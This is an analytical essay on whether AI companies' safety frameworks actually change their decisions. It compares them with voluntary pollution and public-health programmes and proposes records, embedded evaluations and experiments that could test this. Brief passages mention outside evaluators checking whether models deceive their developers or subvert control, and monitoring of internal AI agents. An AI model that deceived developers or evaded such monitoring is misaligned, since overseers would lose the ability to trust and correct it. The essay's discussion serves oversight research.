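Suppose, again with invented figures, that the actual law improves safety by 10 points. Without frameworks to copy, there might have been a 40% chance of no law, a 40% chance of a different law also worth 10 points, and a 20% chance of a stricter law worth 25. The expected improvement without frameworks is then 0 + 4 + 5 = 9 points, so frameworks contributed only 1 point through legislation. If the chances were instead 70%, 15% and 15%, the expected improvement without frameworks would be 5.25 points and their contribution 4.75.

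A weak first law could also lead to a stronger one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, in which companies design their own practices and officials check their claims. If legislators later use that evidence to set minimum standards, most of the frameworks' effect through law may be still to come.

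## What does research on voluntary environmental and industry programmes suggest?

On the whole, research on voluntary programmes for pollution and public health suggests that companies mostly promise what they were already doing, though a few programmes probably did change behaviour. Companies were making such promises long before AI developers wrote safety frameworks, and researchers have often tested their effects. Some studies compared thousands of factories using emissions data that the law required every factory to report, but researchers still disagree about several programmes.

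### The American 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started 33/50 in 1991 as a voluntary programme for companies. It aimed to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from their 1988 level by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. None had to promise a particular cut, and the EPA did not penalise those that dropped out. The EPA reported that the country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*).

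Part of this success came from measuring against 1988, three years before the programme began. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 595 million pounds of reductions reported between 1988 and 1992. Its *Toxic Substances* (1994) attributes about 40% to the period before the programme began and about 26% to companies that never joined. These shares may overlap, so participants made between 34% and 60% of the reductions after the programme started, or roughly 200 to 360 million pounds. Even that range includes any reductions they would have made anyway. Releases of chemicals outside the programme also fell substantially, which suggests that something else was reducing pollution.

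An early baseline can make other programmes look more effective too. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*, a review, reports that a group of American food manufacturers formed in October 2009 pledged to sell a trillion fewer calories in 2012 than in 2007. The companies could therefore count reductions they had made before the pledge.

Bi and Khanna (2008) report in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* that releases of the 33/50 chemicals fell 55% between 1988 and 1995, and that 72% of that fall came after 1991. The other 28%, or about 15 percentage points, came earlier.

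| What the calculation removes | Fall left to explain, as a share of 1988 releases |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 points |
| Reductions before the programme | About 40 points |
| Also the reductions expected if the 1988–1991 trend had continued | About 19 points |

Releases fell by about 15 points in the three years before the programme, or 5 points a year, so the same trend would have cut them by about another 20 points by 1995. The remaining 19 points include reductions by companies that never joined, so they are not an estimate of the programme's effect. The old trend might also have slowed as companies ran out of cheap improvements, in which case the programme could account for more of the fall.

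Other pressures were also reducing releases. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, required companies to phase them out by 1996. These two made up about 14% of releases in 1988 but accounted for about a quarter of the total fall, because their releases fell by 86% while those of the other fifteen fell by 40%. Companies also knew that stricter air-pollution standards were coming for all 17. Publicity had an effect too. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes an advertisement that named large polluters, after which the most prominent ones immediately went to the EPA and pledged to improve.

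### Why economists disagree about 33/50

In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) found that chemical companies that joined the programme reduced their releases more than those that did not. To deal with selection, they estimated each company's probability of joining from its characteristics, then used that probability, instead of the company's actual decision, to explain its releases. This was meant to remove the influence of private reasons for joining, such as a manager who cared about pollution. The method works only if the first step predicts joining correctly and uses at least one characteristic that affects releases only through joining.

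Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) examined more industries over a longer part of the programme. (Madhu Khanna worked on the other 33/50 papers.) In Bi and Khanna's summary, Vidovic and Khanna argue that the effect Khanna and Damon found disappears after accounting for reductions made before the programme and for changes that affected all companies in a given year.

Gamper-Rabindran (2006) excluded the two ozone-depleting chemicals because companies had to phase them out anyway. According to Bi and Khanna, she found that the programme reduced releases in some industries but not in others.

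Two later studies used records of which individual factories had joined. The EPA counted a whole company as a participant even if only one of its factories took part, so counting all of a participating company's factories mixes those that made a commitment with many that did not. In Bi and Khanna's data, participating companies owned 5,832 factories, of which only 1,033 had joined.

Bi and Khanna's model of a factory's releases is, in simplified form:

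releases this year = ρ × releases last year + γ × participation + other influences + the factory's fixed traits

Here ρ measures how slowly a factory changes and γ is the effect of participation. The fixed traits cover lasting differences between factories that nobody can observe directly. Bi and Khanna also used instruments, which are variables meant to predict participation and to affect releases only through it.

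A draft of *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* compared 12,463 factories and found that chemical releases fell at a 35% faster annual rate at those that joined the programme. The effect was not limited to the ozone-depleting chemicals. The published version also reports a significantly faster reduction at participating factories, but the effect is weaker if the analysis counts whole companies as participants.

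Vidovic and Khanna (2011) used a similar method but found no effect. They compared 2,034 factories whose parent companies had all joined the programme, though only some of the factories had committed themselves. This removes differences between companies that joined and companies that didn't. But if a parent company's promise made all its factories cut pollution, the comparison would miss that effect. Bi and Khanna included factories whose parents never joined, so their comparison could detect such an effect, but it is also more exposed to bias from differences between companies.

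Both results can therefore be right, because a company's promise may have reduced its pollution without an individual factory's commitment reducing it further. Similarly, comparing two teams at Anthropic would be a poor way to estimate what the company would do without a policy.

In Bi and Khanna's study, the factories that joined in 1991 made the largest cuts, while later joiners did no better than non-participants. Late joiners could share the programme's good reputation without doing much. xAI's late framework and weak practices fit this pattern, though xAI is also a different kind of company from the first developers to adopt frameworks.

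### Responsible Care, ISO 14001 and greenhouse-gas reports

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care, a code of conduct for members of its trade association, after the 1984 gas disaster in Bhopal. King and Lenox (2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) accounted for the fact that companies chose whether to join, and found that members' factories polluted more than comparable factories owned by non-members. Both studies covered years when members were not required to have outside audits.

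Responsible Care may have attracted companies that needed a better reputation, or membership may have relieved some of the pressure on companies to improve. Only the second would be a harmful effect of the programme. King and Lenox's finding fits either explanation, but the later study adjusted for selection, which makes a harmful effect more plausible.

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. An outside auditor must certify that a facility follows the required procedures, but the standard sets no pollution limits. Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones complied better with air-pollution law, after adjusting for the factors that lead facilities to seek certification. This suggests that Anthropic's yearly outside review, which also checks procedures, may be useful. But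 the facilities already had legal limits that better procedures could help them meet, while AI developers had no comparable limits until recently.

Kim and Lyon (2011) studied a US government register in which companies could voluntarily report reductions in greenhouse gases. Participants could report individual projects, so a company could list its successes while its total emissions rose. Kim and Lyon found that participants as a group reported reductions while their emissions rose, and that emissions from non-participants fell. Vidovic and Khanna cite this finding as a reason to use emissions data that companies are legally required to disclose. A list of safeguards in a system card could mislead in the same way if the developer leaves out the ones it weakened.

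### Coding England's public health pledges

England's Public Health Responsibility Deal is the closest precedent for judging a safety framework commitment by commitment. The government launched it in March 2011, and more than 700 companies, charities and public bodies signed pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity or health at work. The minister responsible hoped it would bring faster progress than legislation, at lower cost.

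The Public Health Responsibility Deal applied to all of England at once, so there was no obvious comparison group. In 2015, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues evaluated its pledges on alcohol (*The Public Health Responsibility Deal*), food (*Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*) and exercise (*Getting England to be more physically active*). They read signatories' plans for keeping their pledges and asked whether each action had already happened or would have happened anyway.

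| Code | Meaning | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probably caused by the Deal | A new action, or an existing plan carried out sooner |
| 2 | Possibly caused by the Deal | An existing programme with planned additions |
| 3 | Not caused by the Deal | The organisation had already acted or was already acting |
| 4 | Impossible to judge | The plan gives too little information |
| 5 | No plan | The organisation signed but submitted nothing |

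Researchers coded the plans individually, then compared their answers in pairs. For the food and alcohol pledges, a third person helped when a pair could not agree, and the pairs rotated so that the same two people did not judge everything.

| Pledges | Actions judged | Probably caused | Possibly caused | Not caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 312 | 26% | 37% | 37% |
| Physical activity | 877 | 15% | 34% | 52% |
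| Alcohol | 432 | 11% | 24% | 65% |

Across the three groups combined, the Deal probably caused 16% of the actions and possibly caused another 32%. Counting all the possible cases would bring the total to 48%. In a later synthesis of the whole evaluation, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018) put the share of probable cases at only 7% for health at work.

Some popular pledges changed almost nothing. Among organisations that pledged to encourage walking and cycling, 41% listed showers, lockers or changing rooms, but the researchers attributed none of these to the Deal. Nearly half of those that signed the salt pledge planned to change their recipes, but the researchers judged that none of this work resulted from the Deal either.

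Voluntary agreements may still work in some cases, despite the salt result. England had been reducing salt since the early 2000s through a programme that combined voluntary agreements with public campaigns, and average salt intake fell by 16%. Alcohol producers had also agreed in 2007 to put health information on labels. The Deal added little partly because it repeated promises like these. Similarly, a safety framework that repeats the White House commitments may add nothing, even if those commitments had an effect.

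The pledge to reduce the amount of alcohol in drinks did much better. The researchers judged that the Deal had probably caused 36% of the actions under this pledge and possibly caused another 43%. The pledge asked companies to change what they sold, and its signatories included major producers and retailers. However, companies increasingly met it by launching and promoting weaker drinks instead of reducing the alcohol in existing ones. If customers bought the new drinks as well as their usual ones, they could drink more alcohol.

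A pledge can also prompt new action because it is easy to fulfil. Just over half of the exercise actions that the Deal probably caused came from a pledge to promote official physical activity guidelines, but advice alone may not make anyone exercise more.

### How reliable are the codes?

Knai and colleagues took companies' plans at face value, which probably made the Deal look more effective than it was. A company that lists a planned new product in its pledge gets a 1, even if it would have launched the product anyway. But the method can also miss real effects. A company already running a programme gets a 3, even if its pledge later saved that programme from budget cuts.

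The researchers tested their method by comparing 27 of the alcohol plans coded 3 with later progress reports, and found that 26 were consistent with the original coding. This doesn't show that the coding was right, because the same company wrote both documents. The researchers also did not run this test on the plans coded 1.

In interviews, two participants also supported the evaluation's findings, against their own interests. One business participant said of the pledges that "99% of them will be what people are doing, anyway". A participant from another organisation admitted that the organisation had chosen pledges it was already delivering.

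### Coding one of Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's promise to protect its models against persistent misuse is a useful test case. The table applies the English method to the biological classifiers that Anthropic switched on for Claude Opus 4.

| Step | Application to the classifiers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one action | Screening prompts and answers for help with biological weapons | Judge this separately from security |
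| Find the start date | Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, 20 months before it activated the classifiers | Look for work or plans before September 2023 |
| Check for earlier work | No public record shows Anthropic building these classifiers before the policy | Code 3 does not fit |
| Read the company's explanation | Anthropic says it developed them to meet the ASL-3 standard | Code 1, at face value |
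| Get a second opinion | A sceptical researcher might object that Claude was becoming more dangerous anyway | Discuss codes 1 and 2 |
| Compare later accounts | Karnofsky also credits the policy | Consistent with code 1 |

The classifiers would probably get a 1 under the English rules, but those rules rely on what the company writes about itself. OpenAI ran a similar filter before its framework required one, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview although its policy did not require it. This outside evidence makes a 2 easier to defend.

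The answer also depends on how finely researchers divide the commitment, because a single code for all of ASL-3 would hide differences between its parts. The two-person rule for access to model weights gets a 3 because Anthropic was discussing it before its first policy, while the limits on outgoing network traffic could get a 1 based on Karnofsky's account.

The English codes also do not record strength, which is the subject of Karnofsky's main claim about the classifiers. A version for AI would need to record separately whether the framework caused a safeguard to exist, arrive sooner or work better. It would also need to weight actions, because counting a powerful classifier and a new paragraph in a system card as one action each would make the total almost meaningless.

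### Audits, penalties and the threat of regulation

In their 2018 synthesis, Knai and colleagues concluded that voluntary agreements need specific targets with deadlines, independent monitoring and clear consequences for failure. The Deal had none of these. Industry representatives held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw it, and six health organisations withdrew from the alcohol group before the launch. Some food companies said they would prefer regulation, because competitors could ignore the Deal without penalty.

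Vidovic and Khanna drew a similar lesson from 33/50, which offered participants little except publicity and technical information. Innes and Sam (2008) note that the EPA promised joining would be "enforcement neutral", neither increasing nor reducing a company's inspections. But we can't tell from a programme without rewards or penalties whether adding them would have worked. The 33/50 programme may also have worked without them. According to Bi and Khanna, Innes and Sam found significant reductions among participants that lasted for three years after the programme ended.

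The evidence for outside audits is a little more direct. ISO 14001 seems to have improved compliance and included such audits, while Responsible Care, which did poorly, did not. However, the two programmes also had different rules and members, so the audits may not explain the difference in results.

A credible threat of regulation might persuade companies to act, but comparing a voluntary programme's participants with non-participants is a poor way to measure this effect, because the threat usually applies to the whole industry. If all companies improve to avoid a new law, participants will look no better than the rest even though the threat worked. The EPA working paper *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (2016) found that participants in Ohio's voluntary Tox-Minus programme did cut emissions covered by the federal Clean Air Act significantly more than non-participants.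 Its results also suggest that the amount of attention companies received from regulators mattered.

| | 33/50 | Responsibility Deal | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the targets | The EPA | Groups dominated by industry | Each developer |
| Evidence of results | Emissions reports required by law | Companies' own progress reports | Mostly companies' own reports, with some outside tests |
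| Penalty for failure | None | None | None at first; fines under some recent laws |
| Prospect of regulation | New air-pollution standards | Some companies joined partly to avoid it | High in 2023, followed by laws in some places |

On most of these points, AI safety frameworks started out more like the Responsibility Deal than like 33/50. Outside reviews and new laws have since brought them closer to the conditions researchers recommend.

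### How far does the comparison hold?

Toxic releases can be measured in pounds, but GAO found that the EPA could not tell whether a reported fall in waste came from cleaner methods, lower production or a new way of estimating. AI developers have no comparable measure of the risk they are trying to reduce. Suppose a safeguard cuts each developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. Across twelve developers over ten years, the expected number of catastrophes would fall from 0.24 to 0.12. That would be a large benefit, but counting catastrophes would not reveal it, because the most likely number is zero in both cases.

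Researchers can measure substitutes, such as how long it takes to get around a classifier, but these cover only some dangers, and the tests change as models improve. There are also too few developers for the methods used on 33/50, which need something that makes a company more likely to join without affecting its behaviour in any other way. An invitation to the Seoul summit is a poor candidate because governments had good reason to invite the developers with the most powerful models, and those developers already faced different pressures from the rest. The EPA created a similar problem when it sent its first invitations to the 600 largest polluters.

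One advantage of having so few developers is that a researcher with access could interview managers at three AI companies about their main decisions, whereas nobody could interview the managers of 12,463 factories about every decision.

The promises also differ in cost. Most of the English pledges were to give people information or more choice, and companies could usually pick actions that suited their business. A costly safeguard such as Anthropic's classifiers is less likely than an advice leaflet to be something the company was doing anyway. But AI developers write their own frameworks, so they have even more freedom than the English companies to promise only what suits them.

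The English results can still serve as a rough starting point when a reader knows nothing else about a commitment. They suggest a probability of between 0.16 and 0.48 that the programme caused the action, rather than the 0.5 used in the earlier example about an employee's testimony. The praise and the admission against interest in that example together multiplied the odds by 6, which would raise the English range to between 0.53 and 0.85. Both ranges are wide mainly because Knai and colleagues could not tell, for almost a third of the actions they judged, whether the Deal was the cause, even though they had the companies' plans.

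## Which records and observations could settle the question?

Knai and colleagues could read companies' plans but not the arguments behind them. The most useful records from AI developers would be those that staff wrote before a decision was made and before anyone had to explain it to outsiders.

| Record | If the framework mattered | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Launch plans from before and after a threshold finding | The date or the safeguards change soon after the finding | The earlier plan already had both, for other reasons |
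| Minutes of safety boards | Executives argue for release and give way to the rule | Members agree on the safeguard before anyone mentions the rule |
| Budget requests | Managers fund requests that cite the framework and refuse similar ones that don't | Both kinds succeed equally often |
| Requests for exemptions | Staff refuse valuable customers because of the rule | Staff refuse just as often on topics the framework leaves out |
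| Drafts of thresholds with engineers' comments | Authors keep a requirement that engineers call hard to meet | Authors adjust it to match existing plans |

Launch plans would be especially useful for Astra. OpenAI was already slowing down because of the Hugging Face break-in when it concluded, on August 6, that the model might have reached Critical. A release schedule from August 5 would show the plan after the break-in but before that conclusion. If the next schedule set a later release date, the break-in would be a poor explanation for the change, unless staff had already been expecting the finding.

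Similar records could test Amodei's broader claim that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Old schedules and sales forecasts would show how much it gave up and whether the policy required it.

A framework can affect a launch plan even if the plan never changes, because managers who expect the policy to require classifiers will schedule that work from the start. A researcher would need to find out when someone first added the classifier work and what reason they gave.

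Budget requests have a different weakness, because staff cite whatever argument they think will work. Whether the argument worked is more informative, but finding out requires records of rejected requests as well.

Exemption requests could show how much money a rule costs a developer, and so could contract reviews. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. If Anthropic lost a contract because of this review, the lost revenue would be a rough estimate of the rule's cost.

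Drafts of the frameworks would help explain recent changes to thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) set its higher biological threshold at models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. By July the weapons only had to be about as damaging as COVID-19, but the model had to replace expertise that perhaps a few hundred specialists have, which is probably a harder condition to meet. Engineers' comments on the drafts might show whether they wanted a clearer test or had noticed that the next model would cross the old threshold.

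### What Anthropic publishes and leaves out

Anthropic publishes more of this kind of material than other developers. In each Risk Report, it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also describe any Roadmap goals it missed, notable changes in its safeguards, and decisions to use powerful models internally between reports. It does not have to say what it would have done without the policy.

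The reports have been candid in places. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August 2026 edition, Mowshowitz found a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. But he assumed that the company had not silently left out the worst of it.

Outside reviewers have found problems that ordinary readers could not. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

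The August report is a clearer example of selective disclosure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its public and private versions. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

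The public wording was consistent with the private estimate but did not show how close the decision was. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends on whether the rate of progress doubles, so a researcher would want to know why the company chose this wording.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is easier to check over time. Anthropic keeps old versions online, grades its own progress, and says it will try not to make goals easier just because it can't meet them. Outsiders can therefore see when a goal changes, but they can't see why it changed.

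In the annual review of Anthropic's procedures, the reviewer could also ask of each major decision whether anyone had proposed a different outcome and, if so, which rule changed it. Staff reports of possible breaches would be another good source, since they probably show where the rules conflicted with other plans. Anthropic documents these reports and updates its board on them every quarter, but it decides whether to tell the public about them.

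### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could get better access to records of actual decisions. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on the arrangement, adds that the team's six members have company laptops and can use internal tools. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

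OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, which it names in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, which studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, which examines how models work internally. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that they lack the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

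| Evaluator | Subject | Limits that matter here |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | Access covers one selected run at first |
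| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

None of these projects is designed to test whether a framework changed a decision. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also omits this question from its recommended starting topics, which are the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls on them, and model alignment. But evaluators could easily add it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, which could include a claim that its policy delayed a release.

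The rules on publication would make this harder at OpenAI. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored the Preparedness Framework, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, as Mowshowitz's article explains. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce similarly promises, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, to list the access it requested and whether OpenAI approved it. If OpenAI regularly refused to release minutes and launch plans, that would be mildly suspicious, though it could have ordinary commercial reasons.

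Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, and METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified. However, one of the preset redaction categories is confidential communication with lawyers, according to Syzov. Lawyers probably take part in many of the discussions a researcher would most want to read about, because breaking a framework can now be illegal.

These terms still improve on some earlier ones. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. For a pilot review of Anthropic's work, METR (2025) received existing internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. Of these sources, the existing documents are the best model for a study of frameworks, because nobody wrote them for the reviewer.

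Evaluators could also do this with fairly small teams. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's autumn assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff a little over eleven weeks and involved about fifteen interviews. A similar effort would probably be enough to reconstruct a few decisions in detail.

### Courts, regulators and former staff

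Regulators will receive some useful reports, but California keeps its submissions confidential. Courts can force companies to hand over documents they would not publish voluntarily. Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins has already made internal emails and sworn testimony public. That case mostly concerned the company's founding, money and control, so its records are more useful for judging what its leaders believed than for showing how a safety threshold affected a model launch.

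California's suit of November 2026 is a more promising source of records because it alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. The state's lawyers have a reason to look for cases where managers ignored a policy, and OpenAI's lawyers have a reason to produce cases where managers deferred to one, so the suit might bring out both. But because the suit is about breaches, neither side needs to prove what OpenAI would have done without a framework. A settlement could also keep most of the documents private.

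Former staff could answer the counterfactual question directly, if they are willing to speak. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026 for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and fear that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, one of the organisations OpenAI has since invited in.

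Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious, which makes their silence less informative. Suppose a framework has no effect and five employees know it. If each independently has a 0.3 probability of saying so publicly, the chance that nobody speaks is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If fear of dismissal lowers that probability to 0.1, the chance of silence rises to 59%. Silence would then be only weak evidence that the framework had some effect, whereas before the dismissals it would have been fairly good evidence.

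Anthropic's policy promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches, and bars contract terms that could stop former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. These promises don't release anyone from ordinary confidentiality duties, so a former employee might feel free to criticise the policy but not to disclose the launch plan that would prove the criticism correct.

### An experiment with published and unpublished goals

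Anthropic says that publishing the Roadmap creates a forcing function. It could test this by comparing how often it meets published goals with how often it meets similar unpublished ones. Any goals that full-time employees can see but that are redacted from the public version would make a poor comparison group, because the company chooses what to redact, and secret security projects may be harder or better funded than the rest.

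A random draw would solve that problem. Teams could list 40 goals that they were willing either to publish or to keep internal. An outsider would then pick 20 at random to publish. A year later, an evaluator who did not know which goals were public would grade all 40.

With invented results, suppose the teams complete 15 of the 20 published goals (75%) and 11 of the 20 unpublished ones (55%). The estimated effect of publication is 20 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is:

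1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 20) ≈ 0.29

The effect could therefore be anywhere from about −9 to 49 points, which is too wide to settle much. If three companies ran the same experiment and together completed 45 of 60 published goals and 33 of 60 unpublished ones, the margin would fall to about 17 points. The range would then be roughly 3 to 37 points, so publication would probably have helped.

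Even a clear gap could be misleading if publication only moved effort from one goal to another. Suppose the teams would have completed 26 of the 40 goals (65%) with no publication at all. They also completed 26 in the experiment, 15 in one group and 11 in the other. Publication would then have raised one group's total by two and lowered the other's by two, with no overall gain. To detect this, companies could keep every goal private for some randomly chosen teams and see whether those teams complete fewer goals in total.

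The experiment would measure only the effect of publicity. Employees would still know about the unpublished goals, and a framework's thresholds might influence them in other ways.

### Plans, predictions and interviews

Before testing a new model for dangerous abilities, a company could write down what it would do for each possible result if it had no framework. It would give the sealed plan to an evaluator, who would open it after the release and compare it with the actual decision. Writing the plan before the tests prevents staff from adjusting their account to fit the outcome.

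The people who write the plan could still distort it. Supporters of the policy might describe a reckless company to make the policy look powerful, while executives worried about a leak might describe a very careful one. Having product managers and safety staff write separate plans would be better. Lawyers might object to the whole idea, because a statement that the company would have released a dangerous model without safeguards would look terrible in court.

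Predictions about the next threshold would take less work, but forecasters must state exactly what would count as success. Bot Mutiny reports, for example, that METR, in its work at Anthropic, estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. Two forecasters could therefore agree on these figures and still disagree about whether the pace of progress had doubled.

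Predictions about what a company does would be easier to score. For models past its AI research threshold, Anthropic's policy lists several projects:

- ambitious research on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- central logs of all critical AI development, with AI systems checking them for problems
- internal testers who find jailbreaks better than the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes

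Anthropic says it has now met this threshold, so people who think the policy matters should expect these projects to speed up more than similar work the policy doesn't mention. Sceptics should expect about the same change in both. Each side could register its prediction now and name an evaluator to judge the result, since the public may never see the internal testers' record.

Interviewers could ask former staff about a particular decision: what managers first proposed, who objected, what changed and when. Asking directly whether the framework mattered would encourage people to defend or attack their old employer, so the interviewer should leave it until the end unless the interviewee mentions it first. Every interviewee should get the same questions in the same order, including some about a decision the framework didn't cover. Two researchers who don't know the interviewees' views on frameworks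 could then code the answers separately.

Researchers should also choose whom to invite from a full list of people who worked on the decision. Volunteers are more likely to have strong feelings about it, so researchers who rely on them might hear mostly from the people who wrote the policy and from its angriest critics.

### A costly rule in a quiet year

The strongest evidence that frameworks change behavior would be a company adopting a costly safeguard that only its framework required, when it had suffered no recent incident and had no legal duty to act. A company might adopt a cheap safeguard just for good publicity. It would probably act with or without a framework after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, or if a law required the safeguard.

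One rule in Anthropic's current policy could produce such an event. It applies if Anthropic has or is about to develop a model past the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can. The obligation ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

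Anthropic could lose much of its lead by following this rule, and SB 53 does not require the delay that the rule does. But late 2026 was a bad time to test the rule's effect, because EU officials were already investigating Anthropic and the company had just delayed its next model anyway.

In a quieter year, a delay that Anthropic attributed to this rule would be strong evidence that frameworks affect what developers do, particularly if sales staff had already promised the model to customers. If Anthropic rewrote the rule shortly before it applied, that would be evidence against an effect. If the company kept deciding that the evidence of its lead was not clear enough, outsiders would struggle to interpret that, because competitors might in fact be close behind. Even a delay could come from the leaders' own caution. A sealed plan from before the tests would therefore help, if it showed that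 they had meant to go ahead in the absence of the policy.
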